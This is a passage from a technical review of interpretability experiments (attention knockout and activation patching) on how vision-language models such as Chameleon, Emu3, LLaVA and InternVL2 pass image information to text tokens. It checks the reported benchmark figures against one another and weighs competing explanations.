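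Cutting those three edges into E would be a useful additional experiment. E would then hold nothing about the picture, but the text could still attend to E, so any other functions it has, such as marking where the picture ends or absorbing spare attention, would stay roughly intact. If Chameleon's performance fell as far as it does when the text can't attend to E, the missing image content would be the cause. If it fell much less, some of the collapse in the original experiment came from losing E's other functions. The test would be imperfect because the model was never trained with an end-of-image token that lacked image content.

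Cutting both the edges into E and the six edges from the image tokens to the text would leave no path from the picture to the answer. This would measure each model's blind score under the same kind of intervention, which is the most important baseline missing from the table. Serra and colleagues' tables include neither condition.

The caption scores allow a rough check on how the two routes combine, because a model without access to the image scores close to zero. If the routes carried separate shares of the content, and the shares simply added up, the losses from blocking each route would sum to about 100% of the normal score. For LLaVA on MS-COCO they do (1% and 99%). For Emu3 the losses are 49% and 14%, which sum to 63%, so each route can apparently make up for part of what is lost when the other is blocked. For Chameleon-7B they are about 92% and 40%, which sum to well over 100%. Either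 Chameleon's text tokens can't use the information from the image tokens without the end-of-image token, or the blocking does some damage beyond removing image content.

The 40% drop is also hard to reconcile with the earlier version's description of the comparison condition as causing only a small drop in performance. That description is accurate for ImageNet, but on captions, with the end-of-image token alone, Chameleon-7B reaches about three fifths of its normal score and Chameleon-34B about two thirds. That is still a remarkable amount for one token, but captions evidently contain information that the text doesn't get from it.

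### Emu3's questions and Chameleon's last image token

Serra and colleagues state that in the models with a bottleneck, removing attention to the end-of-image token hurts performance more than removing attention to all the image tokens. This holds for the MS-COCO captions charted alongside the statement, but not for Emu3 on VQAv2. Emu3 scores 0.48 when its text tokens can't attend to the end-of-image token and 0.42 when they can't attend to the image tokens, so the image tokens matter more for answering these questions. With 2,000 questions, the sampling error on each score is about 0.01, so the gap is very unlikely to be noise.

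This difference between captions and questions makes sense because the end-of-image token can't depend on the question. A one-sentence caption needs roughly the content of a good general summary, but a question can be about anything, including the number on a bus. Emu3 might get the gist from the end-of-image token and the details from the image tokens. The knockout results are consistent with this but don't test it directly.

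The Emu3 in the table is a version that Serra and colleagues fine-tuned on 37,500 examples from the VQAv2 and MS-COCO training sets and 150,000 visual instructions. That training could have strengthened or weakened either route, so the result may not apply to the model as BAAI released it.

Chameleon-7B's last image token is a second exception. When the text can't read it, the model's MS-COCO score drops from 0.48 to 0.32, its Flickr30k score from 0.34 to 0.20 and its VQAv2 accuracy from 0.51 to 0.42. The two captioning scores fall by a third or more, which contradicts Serra and colleagues' claim that no special token apart from the end-of-image token plays a significant role because blocking the others doesn't noticeably affect any benchmark. The claim does hold for the 32nd image token, and it nearly holds for Chameleon-34B, where blocking the first or the last image token lowers scores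 by at most 0.03 on any benchmark.

The last image token also accounts for most of what Chameleon-7B loses in the comparison condition. VQAv2 accuracy is 0.42 when only the last image token is blocked and 0.40 when all 1,024 are. For MS-COCO captions in the earlier version, the score falls from 0.35 to 0.25 with the last token blocked and to 0.21 with all of them blocked. Much of the transfer that bypasses the end-of-image token therefore seems to depend on the one other position that can attend to the entire image, rather than being spread over the picture.

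The last token's contribution is less clear. If it is an attention sink, blocking it does damage by disturbing the attention of the text positions. It may instead carry a second summary that contains little information about the animal's class but helps with captions. In that case, "two-token bottleneck" would describe Chameleon-7B slightly better.

### How well a model can do without seeing the picture

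A VQAv2 score is hard to interpret without knowing what the model would score by guessing. Goyal, Khot and colleagues (2016), in *Making the V in VQA Matter*, designed the dataset to make guessing harder by pairing each question with two similar pictures that have different answers. Even so, always answering "yes" scored 26% on the test set, and a model trained on the questions alone scored 44%. The question-only model scored 67% on yes/no questions, 32% on questions with numerical answers and 27% on the rest.

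Newer models know more about what the world usually looks like. For *DatBench* (2026), the training-data company DatologyAI gave 27 models the questions without the pictures and found that over 70% of the VQAv2 questions could be answered from language knowledge alone. For example, a model asked for the color of a toilet can guess white. The 70% figure pools all 27 models, so a single model would score lower.

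These floors affect how to interpret the VQAv2 scores. Chameleon-34B drops from 0.59 to 0.39 when its text tokens can't attend to the end-of-image token. That is below the score of the question-only model, so Chameleon-34B might be getting nothing from the picture. Pixtral and VILA-U score 0.37 and 0.39 without their image tokens, and their captions show that they get almost no information from the picture.

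The same reasoning applies to the comparison condition, in which the text can't read the image tokens. Chameleon-7B scores 0.40 on VQAv2 in this condition and Emu3 scores 0.42, but a blind model can also reach scores in this range. Emu3 had seen VQAv2 questions during fine-tuning, so it could have learned which answers are common. The end-of-image token alone may therefore give these models almost no help with VQAv2 questions, and Chameleon-7B's 0.25 without the token may reflect some extra damage beyond the loss of visual information. Alternatively, Chameleon-7B may guess badly, and 0.25 may be what it scores without visual information, since always answering "yes" scores about as much.

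Only testing each model without the image could settle this, because scores without images vary widely. In *Test-Time Training for Modality Order Consistency in Vision-Language Models* (2026), Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 27% without images on one multiple-choice benchmark and 59% on another. On the open questions in *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (2026), several models fell from 40–69% to 5–9% when the researchers withheld the image. The evidence for Chameleon's bottleneck therefore comes mainly from the captions and the ImageNet overlap, where a model without the image scores close to zero and the end-of-image token clearly supports much higher scores.

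LLaVA's 0.00 on VQAv2, by contrast, is too low to be explained by the loss of visual information alone. Allowing for rounding, its accuracy was below 0.5%. Roughly 40% of the questions have "yes" or "no" as the answer, so a model that couldn't use the image but still answered those questions "yes" or "no" at random would score far higher. LLaVA must have almost entirely stopped giving usable short answers, as must Janus, which also scored 0.00.

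One innocent explanation would be that the models detected the missing picture and declined to answer. In *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026) showed ten models blank or unrelated pictures to test how often this happens. Before any extra training, the models gave answers the picture couldn't support in 45% to 88% of cases. So some models decline fairly often, but one that declines almost every time would be very unusual.

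Broken output seems more likely, because image tokens fill most of LLaVA's prompt, and cutting them all off at every layer gives the text positions attention outputs unlike any they received in training. Even a milder loss of visual input can degrade such a model's language performance. *Bridging the Missing-Modality Gap* (2026) reports that LLaVA answered text-only exam questions consistently worse than Vicuna, the language model it was built from.

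The end-of-image token is still ruled out as the main route in LLaVA, since blocking it doesn't reduce the model's accuracy on VQAv2. But the drop from 0.80 to 0.00 exaggerates how much of LLaVA's VQAv2 accuracy comes from the image. Pixtral's drop from 0.79 to 0.37 is probably a better guide to that share in a model of this kind.

### Markers between several images

Serra and colleagues used one picture per prompt. With several pictures, a model also has to distinguish which image tokens belong to which picture, and the markers around each picture matter even in models with distributed transfer. *Enhancing Multi-Image Understanding through Delimiter Token Scaling* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2026) studied these markers mainly in Qwen2.5-VL-3B, which has one special token before each picture and another after it. On Mantis, a benchmark of questions about several images, the model scored 59.91%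 with the markers, 53.92% when another special token replaced them and 53.46% when they were removed.

Lee and colleagues describe the loss as approximately 10 percentage points, but by their figures it is 6.0 to 6.5 points, or about 10% of the original score. The percentages fit a test of 217 questions, with 130, 117 and 116 correct answers, so the loss amounts to 13 or 14 questions. Replacing the markers lowered the score about as much as removing them, which suggests that the model depends on these particular tokens, not just on having a separator.

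Their attention maps suggest how the markers help. With the markers, tokens within a picture attend strongly to each other and to their own picture's marker, and the maps show a separate block for each picture that disappears when the markers are absent. Lee and colleagues argue that each marker tags its picture's tokens. If every token of the third picture gives a large weight p to the same marker with value vector v, they all receive the same extra term, p·v, which distinguishes them from the tokens of other pictures. For tokens in the third picture, the term from their own marker was about 15 times as large as the one from the second picture's marker and 30 times as large as the one from the first.

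The causal mask prevents a picture's tokens from attending to the marker that comes after them, so the tag they receive must come mainly from the opening marker. Information flows in the opposite direction in Chameleon's bottleneck, where the end-of-image token collects content from the image tokens and passes it to the text.

Lee and colleagues then strengthened the markers by multiplying their residual-stream vectors by a constant greater than 1. Doing this in the first four layers of Qwen2.5-VL-3B raised its Mantis score to 63.13% and roughly halved the attention from the third picture to the first two. Doing it in layers 22 to 25 lowered the score to 54.84%. When they replaced the markers with another special token and strengthened that, the score was 53.00%, so strengthening any token between the pictures isn't enough to produce the gain.

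The method also raised LLaVA-OneVision-7B's Mantis score from 62.21% to 64.06%, with ordinary line breaks as the markers. The gain is only four questions, which is weak evidence by itself, but all nine models in the main comparison improved on Mantis. Serra and colleagues' finding that LLaVA-OneVision does equally well without its end-of-image token may therefore apply only to prompts with a single image.

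## Experiments that block image tokens and question tokens

Blocking attention from the text to every image token ruins LLaVA's answers, but it doesn't show which text positions need information from the image, or in which layers. To find out, several research groups blocked smaller sets of attention connections in models built on a pretrained language model.

### Describing a picture from the prompt alone

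Kaduri and colleagues gave InternVL2-76B, an open-weight model, 80 photographs from COCO and the instruction "describe the image". They first measured how the answer tokens distribute their attention. Question tokens make up less than 5% of the sequence, but after the first few layers they receive over 60% of the answer tokens' attention. Image tokens receive a large share only in layers 0 to 5, though their share rises modestly again between layers 20 and 40.

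Some of that 60% may have little to do with the picture. In a later test, Kaduri and colleagues count 60 tokens as the question, but "describe the image" accounts for only a few of them. The rest are presumably from the chat template. These may include an attention-sink token at the start of the prompt, and perhaps also InternVL2's own end-of-image token, which the researchers didn't test separately.

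They then blocked edges from the image tokens and compared each new description with the model's normal one. GPT-4 listed the objects in both descriptions and matched the lists. Precision P is the share of objects in the new description that also appear in the normal one, recall R is the share of objects in the normal description that survive in the new one, and the score combines them:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

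For a photograph of a cat in a bathroom sink, one description generated with the block mentioned only the cat and the sink, two of the seven objects in the normal description. Precision is 1, recall is 2/7 and F1 is 0.44. Because GPT-4 is inconsistent about what counts as an object, F1 reaches at most about 0.8 even when the block has no real effect.

When the answer's tokens couldn't attend to the image tokens in any layer, F1 averaged 0.4, about half the practical maximum. The model still named the main objects and some of their spatial relations, so the prompt positions must have already absorbed that information from the image. It omitted some details and made others up. For example, it described a Marine's white cap as black and left out his phone, and in another image it mentioned a pigeon but not the bagel it was standing on.

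Blocking the question tokens from reading the image tokens reduced F1 to 0, even though the answer tokens could still read the whole image. Kaduri and colleagues take this to confirm that the question tokens hold a compressed representation of the image that the model depends on. But the outputs suggest that F1 fell to 0 because the model didn't attempt an answer. It either said it had no access to an image or kept repeating "I'm sorry".

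The final token belongs to the blocked group, so the model had to begin its answer without any information from the image. An apology is a reasonable way to begin in that case, and the words that follow tend to continue it. A fairer test would supply the opening words "The image shows" before applying the block. Without that test, the F1 of 0.4 is stronger evidence of what the prompt positions hold than the F1 of 0 is of how much the model depends on them.

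*What Keeps Vision-Language Models Looking at the Image?* (2026) separates the two effects more cleanly because it measures the damage from blocking the answer's tokens against a baseline in which the question tokens have the same access to the image.

### The middle layers do most of the work

Kaduri and colleagues also started the block at different layers, leaving the earlier layers intact. F1 rose steeply as the starting point moved from layer 20 to layer 40, and blocks that began after layer 40 had hardly any effect. They then blocked every layer except 20 to 40. F1 was between 0.75 and 0.81, close to the maximum, even when neither question nor answer tokens could attend to image tokens outside those layers. About a quarter of the model's layers are therefore enough to transfer nearly all the image information needed for a description.

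In LLaVA-1.5-7B, a much smaller model, the corresponding range was layers 4 to 20, about half of its layers. InternVL2's answer tokens attend to the image most in layers 0 to 5, which are outside the range the model needs. This is another reason not to judge a route by its attention weights.

The middle layers also seem to be where the answer picks up details. Kaduri and colleagues studied 231 objects, from 68 pictures, that the model normally mentioned but left out when its answer tokens couldn't attend to the image. In the middle layers of the intact model, attention from the tokens naming each object peaked on that object, or within one image token of it, in almost 73% of cases. This is only attention evidence, but it concerns objects that the model left out when the direct route was blocked, so the two results support each other.

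### How little of the picture the model needs to keep

If question tokens hold the gist and a few image tokens hold the details, the model should be able to work without most image tokens. To test this, Kaduri and colleagues had InternVL2 process a picture once with the instruction "describe the image". They kept the vectors of the question tokens and of the image tokens that drew the most attention in each layer, and discarded the rest. The model then answered new yes/no questions from MME, a benchmark of visual perception.

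| What the model could use | Tokens | Accuracy on MME |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Everything | 1,695 | 84.8% |
| Question tokens and top 5% of image tokens | 201 | 81.5% |
| Question tokens and top 2% of image tokens | 151 | 77.2% |
| Top 2% of image tokens | 91 | 62.4% |
| Question tokens | 60 | 61.0% |
| A written description, given to GPT-4 | 172 | 73.2% |

The 201-token version keeps 96% of the normal accuracy with about an eighth of the tokens. (The paper's text gives reductions of 12 to 20 times, which its own token counts don't support.)

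Guessing gets about 50% of yes/no questions right, so the question tokens alone add 11 percentage points, the top 2% of image tokens alone add 12, and the two together add 27. The separate gains sum to 23 points, which is most of the combined gain, although Kaduri and colleagues describe the result as a non-trivial fusing of information.

The question tokens alone do best on tasks where a general impression of the image helps. They reach 70% or more on celebrities, artworks, scenes and film posters, but only 47% on counting and on color, which is no better than guessing. The new questions came later in the sequence, so these tokens couldn't adapt to them, and the same is true of Chameleon's end-of-image token.

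Image tokens therefore contribute quite unevenly to distributed transfer. *Aligning What Vision-Language Models See and Perceive with Adaptive Information Flow* (2026) found the same unevenness in LLaVA-1.5-7B by ranking image tokens by attention and blocking the text from attending to some of them. Blocking high-attention tokens reduced performance considerably, while blocking low-attention ones had little effect. The other image tokens could still attend to the blocked ones, so some of the blocked content could have reached the text indirectly.

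### Two transfers into the question, then one out of it

Short answers allow more precise measurement because the experimenter can track the probability of a single correct word. Zhang, Yadav and colleagues (2024), who are not the Zhang team that studied attention sinks, did this with four LLaVA models in *Cross-modal Information Flow in Multimodal Large Language Models*. They used six types of GQA question, with 570 to 1,000 examples of each, and kept only the ones the model answered correctly. Typical questions are "Is the door to the right or to the left of the bed?" and "What was used to make the door, wood or metal?"

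They blocked one group of edges at a time, in a window of nine consecutive layers, and moved the window through the model. If the correct word has probability p₁ normally and p₂ with the block, the effect is

change = (p₂ − p₁) / p₁

A drop from 0.90 to 0.63 counts as −30%, although the model would still give the right answer. The main results come from LLaVA-1.5-13B, which has 40 layers:

| Edges blocked | Change in the correct word's probability | Layers |
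| --- | --- | --- |
| Image tokens to question tokens | about −60% on average | 0–4 |
| Image tokens to question tokens | about −21% on average for four question types, less for two | around 10 |
| Question tokens to final token | up to about −30% | middle |
| Image tokens to final token | negligible, except slightly for one question type | – |
| Final token to itself | negligible | – |

To find out what information each of the two transfers carries, Zhang and colleagues blocked the image tokens that cover objects named in the question separately from the other image tokens. Blocking the other tokens accounted for most of the early drop, and blocking the object tokens accounted for most of the later one. They interpret this to mean that the question tokens first take in general information about the whole image, then specific information about the relevant objects, and then pass the result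 to the final token.

The evidence is stronger for the later transfer than for the early one. Objects usually cover a small part of a picture, so a large effect from blocking only their tokens is hard to attribute to general disturbance. The large effect in the early layers comes from blocking most of the image, which also changes the question tokens' attention much more. A control that blocked the same number of randomly chosen tokens would help distinguish the effect of losing content from the effect of disturbance.

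The early drop was also much smaller in LLaVA-1.5-7B. Kaduri and colleagues found that this model performs well when it can access the image only in layers 4 to 20, so the early transfer may matter only in some models.

Blocking question tokens from the final token may also lower the probability of the correct word because those edges carry the question itself. Without information about whether the user asked about wood or about left and right, the model is less likely to produce the correct word, even if no visual information ever used that route. Zhang and colleagues also ran the underlying language model on written captions followed by the same questions, without a picture. Information from the question again reached the final token mainly in the middle layers, so this part of the pattern evidently doesn't require an image.

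A separate test supports their timing without this problem. In LLaVA-1.6-13B, they deleted the image tokens from the last 20 layers, which blocks every route from those tokens in those layers. Accuracy on the six question types stayed the same, and the model ran about 40% faster. For short answers to questions like these, the necessary information from the image tokens has reached the text by about halfway through the network.

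### Removing an object, or hiding it from the final token

Neo, Ong and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models*, replaced selected image tokens at the language model's input with an average image token, computed from 50,000 photographs. To rule out guesses from the surroundings, they used only pictures with a small object that the model could name when it was visible but not when it was covered with noise. The model had to describe the picture, confirm that the object was there, or answer an open question such as "What is on the bed?" The table gives the share of originally correct responses that became wrong in LLaVA-1.5.

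| Tokens replaced | Average number | Description | Yes/no question | Open question |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Those covering the object | 12.6 | 33% | 15% | 33% |
| The same and their immediate neighbors | 33.4 | 72% | 51% | 87% |
| Tokens with unusually long vectors | 3.1 | 5% | 0% | 3% |
| Those a gradient method ranks highest | 40 | 49% | 36% | 50% |
| Random ones | 40 | 2% | 0% | 0% |

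Information about an object is therefore mostly in the image tokens at and right next to its location. Random tokens hardly matter, and neither do the few tokens with very long vectors, which could have held a summary of the scene. The loss of accuracy stated in the abstract, over 70%, applies to descriptions and open questions but not to yes/no questions.

The dataset has 4,318 pictures, but the LLaVA-1.5 percentages for descriptions and yes/no questions are all multiples of 1/39 or 1/41, so each is probably based on about 40 pictures. A second model, LLaVA-Phi, lost even more (83%, 86% and 96% with the neighbors included). Its figures for those two tests are consistent with samples of several hundred pictures or more. *Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision-Language Models* (2026) repeated the comparison on three models. Replacing object tokens again did much more damage than replacing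 the same number of random or gradient-selected tokens, and it hurt the models' ability to locate an object more than their ability to classify it.

These replacements show where the information enters the language model, but not how it reaches the answer. To study that, Neo and colleagues asked open questions about 100 pictures, started the model's answers with "It is a", and used attention knockout to stop the final token from reading the object's tokens and their immediate neighbors. When they blocked this attention in ten consecutive layers, the model kept 99–100% of its performance for early layers, 90% for layers 11 to 20, 82% for layers 15 to 24 and 89% for the last layers. When they blocked it in all layers, the model kept 67%.

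In comparison, blocking the final token from all the *other* image tokens, which are far more numerous, left 82% when done in all layers. Neo and colleagues conclude that the final token gets information directly from the object's tokens in the middle to late layers.

The results of Neo and colleagues also suggest a second route. The model kept two thirds of its performance when the final token couldn't attend to the object's tokens at any layer, so a large part of the information must have reached it through other tokens. The question tokens are the most obvious candidates, but Neo and colleagues didn't test them by blocking the edges from image tokens to question tokens.

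### Why the two accounts conflict

Zhang and colleagues found almost no effect from blocking the edges between the image tokens and the final token, while Neo and colleagues found a clear effect from blocking only the edges between the object's tokens and the final token. The number of blocked layers doesn't explain the difference, because it was nearly the same in both studies (nine and ten). The metrics also differ, but Zhang and colleagues measured the change in probability, which should be more sensitive, so they should have detected a direct route at least as easily.

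The two studies also used somewhat different models, but Zhang and colleagues report similar findings for LLaVA-1.5-7B, the size that Neo and colleagues say they used. The studies also disagree about the late layers. Zhang and colleagues deleted the image tokens from the second half of the network without hurting performance, whereas Neo and colleagues found that performance fell by 11% with a block that began at layer 21 of a 32-layer model.

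The most promising explanation is that the tasks differ. Neo and colleagues asked the model to name an object that the question didn't mention. In three of the six GQA types, the question offers two options, and in a fourth the answer is yes or no, so the model only has to check the image against words already in the question. The only GQA type with a slight direct effect asks an open question, such as "In which part of the image is the dog?" Salazar and colleagues later replaced internal states instead of blocking edges, and confirmed that information takes different routes through the same model for different tasks.

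*Causal Tracing of Object Representations in Large Vision Language Models* (2025) also describes a staged process. Visual information develops first in the object's image tokens, then in the middle layers at the word that names the object in the question, and last at the final token. That order makes sense when the question names the object, but "What is on the bed?" contains no word for the object the model has to identify.

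### An early candidate for a summary in LLaVA

Before any of these knockouts, an attention analysis in *Understanding Information Storage and Transfer in Multi-modal Large Language Models* (Basu, Grayson and colleagues, 2024) had suggested something close to a bottleneck in LLaVA. The analysis used factual questions about pictures, such as which film "this director" made, and measured how much each image token contributes, through attention, to the last word of the phrase that refers to the picture. The measure includes the value vectors, so an attention sink would score low.

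The contributions were highest in the first attention layer and came mainly from the last 36 or so of the 576 image tokens. Basu and colleagues suggested that these tokens might summarize the image and left the question for future work.

Neo and colleagues tested whether LLaVA relies on a summary of the image in the last row of image tokens. They blocked that row from attending to all the other image tokens. Performance stayed at 100% for every range of layers, and they concluded that the model doesn't rely on such a summary, at least for identifying objects.

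The test is weaker than it looks, though, because LLaVA-1.5's image tokens form a 24 × 24 grid, so the last row contains only 24 of the roughly 36 tokens in question. More importantly, Basu and colleagues saw the transfer in the *first* attention layer, before the late tokens could have received information from other tokens inside the language model. Any summary in the late tokens would have to come from CLIP, whose attention is bidirectional, and blocking edges in the language model would not remove it. The direct test would be to block the text tokens from attending to those 36 tokens.

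Still, the replacement experiments suggest that a general summary of this kind doesn't matter much for naming objects. When Neo and colleagues replaced 250 random image tokens, which would on average include about 16 of the last 36, the model answered 83% of the open questions correctly. The late tokens may get more attention simply because they are closest to the question.

### Many heads, and only a few receiving positions

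A group knockout normally disables every attention head in a layer at once. In *Interpreting Attention Heads for Image-to-Text Information Flow in Large Vision-Language Models*, Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025) investigated which heads carry the image information by asking ten models "What is the main object in the image?"

To limit the damage that knockout itself can cause, Kim and colleagues kept the image positions but replaced their keys and values with averages over 100 other images. The text could still attend to these positions, but they no longer held the content of any particular image.

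Blocking heads one at a time revealed little. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, in 80% of cases no single head accounted for more than 5% of the score of the correct word. Other heads may make up for a missing one, so Kim and colleagues blocked a random 75% of the heads, repeated this 10,000 times for each picture, and fitted a linear model to the results:

π̂(x) = x·θ + b

Here x lists which heads are intact (1) or blocked (0), and π̂ is the predicted score of the correct word, scaled so that 0 is the score with all heads blocked and 1 is the score with none blocked. Each head's entry in θ estimates its contribution. The correlation between predicted and true scores was above 0.88 in all ten models.

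The important heads were mostly in the middle and later layers, which agrees with the group knockouts. A head's importance did not correlate significantly with how much attention it gave the image. In the LLaVA models, the early heads attended heavily to the image but were not important. Kim and colleagues could restore 80% of the score with a small set of heads, but they had to block a much larger set to bring the score below 20%. This difference grew with model size. These models therefore transfer visual information redundantly across heads as well as across image tokens.

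Using only the heads needed to keep at least 80% of the score, they then blocked the image from one text token at a time. Image information went to the final token, the colon in "ASSISTANT:", and to parts of the word "ASSISTANT". The chat template adds this text before the model's reply. The words of the question received no significant image information. When only three of the "ASSISTANT:" tokens could receive image information, LLaVA-1.5-7B kept 97.7% of the score it had with the selected heads.

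This helps explain the two thirds that survived in the experiment by Neo and colleagues, because when only the final token is blocked, the rest of "ASSISTANT" can still attend to the object and pass the information on. It also complicates the idea that question tokens store the image. Kaduri and colleagues grouped all the non-image tokens in the prompt together, so the content they found there could be largely in template tokens rather than the words "describe the image". However, they studied longer answers and a different version of InternVL2, and nobody has repeated their block on the template tokens alone.

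### Answer options as places to check the picture

If the words of a question receive little visual information when they could apply to any picture, they should receive more when they describe something specific. Testa, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested such a case in *From Vision to Language*. They showed Qwen2.5-VL-7B and LLaVA-OneVision-7B short videos, as 16 frames each, and asked the models to choose the correct one of two Italian descriptions. The descriptions differ in one detail, such as whether a girl is upset because of a cockroach or a loud noise.

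Testa and colleagues inserted each description as the model's response and counted the more probable one as its choice. They then blocked different parts of the text from attending to the video in all layers. They used 1,600 pairs for each kind of difference. The table gives the change in accuracy in percentage points.

| Text that can't read the video | Qwen2.5-VL, spatial | Qwen2.5-VL, causal | LLaVA-OneVision, spatial | LLaVA-OneVision, causal |
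| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Instruction to choose | +0.1 | −0.8 | −0.6 | −0.3 |
| Option A | −5.0 | −7.9 | −7.9 | −8.8 |
| Option B | −2.6 | −4.9 | −6.5 | −8.5 |
| The user's whole text | −11.8 | −15.5 | −10.6 | −12.6 |
| Response | −0.4 | +0.3 | −1.4 | +0.2 |

Without any video, accuracy in these four cases is 13 to 19 points lower than normal. Blocking the user's whole text from accessing the video therefore removes 80% to 90% of what the video contributes, while blocking the response removes very little. Within the options, nouns were consistently among the words whose access to the video mattered most.

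Blocking the response has only a small effect here, whereas Kaduri and colleagues found an F1 of 0.4 when they blocked the answer. A free description has to name objects that the prompt doesn't mention. Here, the response repeats one of the options word for word, and the model has already compared those words with the video.

Results differed for questions about the order of events. Blocking the user's text lowered accuracy by 5 points in Qwen2.5-VL and 11 in LLaVA-OneVision, but the models scored only 43% and 44% without blocking, below the 50% expected from guessing. Much of the problem comes from the wording. For pairs built on the word "while", which make up about a third of the set, accuracy was 13% and 17% with the video and similarly low without it. When a model prefers the wrong sentence regardless of the video, these knockouts are weak evidence of how it processes the order of events.

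### When every route looks unnecessary

A large loss after a group knockout shows that the model needs the blocked edges under the conditions of the block, provided a control rules out general disturbance. The model may normally use those edges even if the loss is small.

Salazar and colleagues give a particularly clear example with Qwen3-VL-4B, which names colored shapes with 100% accuracy when it gets the picture and 24.5% when it doesn't. In separate tests, they blocked the final token from attending to the image tokens in all layers, the question tokens from attending to the image tokens, and the final token from attending to the question tokens. Accuracy stayed at 100% each time. Taken individually, these results would suggest that the model needs neither the direct route from image tokens to the final token nor the route through the question tokens, although it can't do the task without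 visual information. Replacing internal states showed that the model normally uses the direct route, even though blocking that route didn't reduce accuracy.

For spatial relations in natural photographs, preventing the question tokens from attending to the image tokens lowered the same model's performance by 35 percentage points, but preventing the final token from attending to the question tokens lowered it by only 1.5. If the information passed through the question tokens and from them directly to the final token, both blocks should do similar damage. Salazar and colleagues left the prompt's special tokens unblocked and suggest that the information may have reached the final token through those, although the model could also have switched to the direct route from the image tokens to the final token.

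## Experiments that replace internal states with those of another image

Knockout couldn't show which route Qwen3-VL-4B normally uses to name a shape, because the model answered correctly whichever route the experimenters blocked. Patching leaves every route open and changes the internal state at one position.

Suppose the model is given an image of a hippopotamus followed by "This animal is a", and the experimenter overwrites one vector with the corresponding vector from a run on an image of a jaguar. All the other positions still hold information from the hippopotamus image. If the model now outputs "jaguar", later computation used the replacement vector in preference to the information at the other positions.

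An unchanged answer is harder to interpret. The vector may not have held the animal's identity at that layer, or other positions may have influenced the answer more. The patched position may also have recovered the hippopotamus's identity in later layers, where it can still attend to the original image tokens.

### Swapping the end-of-image token

Serra and colleagues chose 20 varied ImageNet animal classes and arranged them in ten pairs, such as hippopotamus and jaguar or bald eagle and barn spider, with 100 photographs per class. They replaced the end-of-image token's vector with the one from the other animal, one layer at a time. (Chameleon-34B refused to complete the original sentence, so its prompt also told it to answer with a single word, number or short phrase.)

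Their similarity score compares the patched run's probabilities for the next word, q, with those from the normal run on the other animal, p:

similarity = Σ_w min(q(w), p(w))

The sum covers every word w in the vocabulary. With only three words, it might look like this:

| Next word | Normal jaguar run | Hippopotamus run after the patch | Smaller value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| jaguar | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
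| hippopotamus | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| cat | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

The similarity is 0.75, on a scale from 0 for distributions with no words in common to 1 for identical distributions. The score for two animals can be fairly high before any patch, because both runs may give some probability to the same general words, so the rise in the score matters more than its level. Serra and colleagues also counted how often the new animal's name became more probable than the original animal's.

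In both Chameleon models, the similarity rose sharply when the patch came after about 30% of the layers, and it peaked at 0.86. The new animal overtook the original in about 90% of cases. In Emu3, the similarity peaked at 0.70, and the new animal overtook the original in about 75% of cases. Patching did not change LLaVA's answers at any layer.

If a patch only erased the original animal's identity, the model would have to guess between the two names and would pick the new one about half the time. Chameleon's 90% is far above that. Emu3's 75% is less decisive and probably means that other positions still supplied the original animal in many cases.

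The patching results are better evidence for the bottleneck than the knockout results. Blocking the end-of-image token might also have removed some function unrelated to the picture, but a patched vector should still serve that function because it comes from a real picture. The model could also still read the original picture's image tokens, yet its answer usually matched the picture that the patched end-of-image token came from.

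The swap starts to work about 30% of the way through Chameleon-7B's 32 layers, near layer 10. This is roughly where the earlier measurements show its ordinary image tokens losing their class information. If the end-of-image token is patched before then, it can presumably still collect information about the original animal from those tokens.

However, the experiment tested only animal names. Emu3 did worse on VQAv2 without its image tokens than without its end-of-image token, so the same swap might have a much weaker effect on answers about colors, numbers or small objects.

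Serra and colleagues point out that such an influential token makes the model's answers easier both to control and to corrupt. Anyone who can edit the model's internal states can change what it reports about a picture by editing one vector, and a small disturbance of that vector could also make the answer wrong. Serra and colleagues didn't test an attack. An attacker without access to the internal states would have to alter the picture so that the model computes a misleading vector.

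### An unchanged answer doesn't locate the information

Serra and colleagues take LLaVA's unchanged answers as a sign that its visual information is distributed over many image tokens. The swap alone can't establish that, because it would also have had no effect if all the information reached the text through the question tokens, or through a single image token in the middle of the picture. To locate the information, an experimenter has to replace the states at other positions until the answer changes.

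Nooralahzadeh, Rohanian and colleagues (2026), in *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness*, did this with recolored objects such as a blue banana. They asked each model for the object's color and replaced states at one layer with those from a picture of a yellow banana. This layer was near the point where the final token's vector, read with the logit lens, first favors "blue" over "yellow". The table gives the share of 100 pictures where the answer switched from the color shown to the usual one, across nine models.

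| Positions replaced | Answers that switched |
| --- | --- |
| All | 60–84% |
| Image tokens | 51–84% |
| Text tokens | 0–2% |
| Final token | 0–1% |

The nine models include Janus-Pro, a later relative of Janus, and three versions of LLaVA. In these four, replacing the image tokens had practically the same effect as replacing everything. This is direct evidence that the image tokens still supply the color at that depth.

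In Qwen2-VL-7B, replacing the states of all tokens switched 82 answers, replacing only those of the image tokens switched 57, and replacing only those of the text tokens switched none. For the 25 pictures whose answers switched only in the first case, the text tokens apparently held enough information about the color to preserve the original answer when the image tokens were replaced, but not enough to switch the answer when they alone were replaced.

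### Routes that depend on the task

Salazar and colleagues extended this approach to compare the direct and text-mediated routes. They worked mainly with Qwen3-VL-4B and repeated the main tests on InternVL3.5-4B and LLaVA-1.5-7B. They replaced the image tokens, the question tokens or the final token, each group separately, in three tasks:

| Task | Typical question | Difference between paired synthetic pictures |
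| --- | --- | --- |
| Recognition | What is the shape of the object in the image? | Another shape in the same place |
| Spatial relations | Where is the circle in relation to the star? | One of the two shapes moved |
| Localization | Where is the circle in the image? | The only shape moved |

The synthetic set has 400 pictures per task, showing colored shapes on a white background. The natural pictures are mostly photographs from collections such as COCO and Visual Genome. For the two spatial tasks, Salazar and colleagues made the second picture of each natural pair by flipping the first, which turns "left" into "right". For recognition, they paired photographs that show different objects but share a question, such as "What is the person holding?" They patched only pairs for which the model answered correctly on both pictures.

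The restoration score is 0 when a patch changes nothing and 1 when it makes the second picture's answer as probable as in a normal run on that picture.

One test replaced the internal states of the question tokens at every layer with those from another image and left the image tokens unchanged, so the two groups held information from different images. The table gives the share of answers that followed the information in the question tokens for three sizes of Qwen3-VL.

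| Task | Pictures | 4B | 8B | 32B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Recognition | synthetic | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| | natural | 3% | 0% | 0% |
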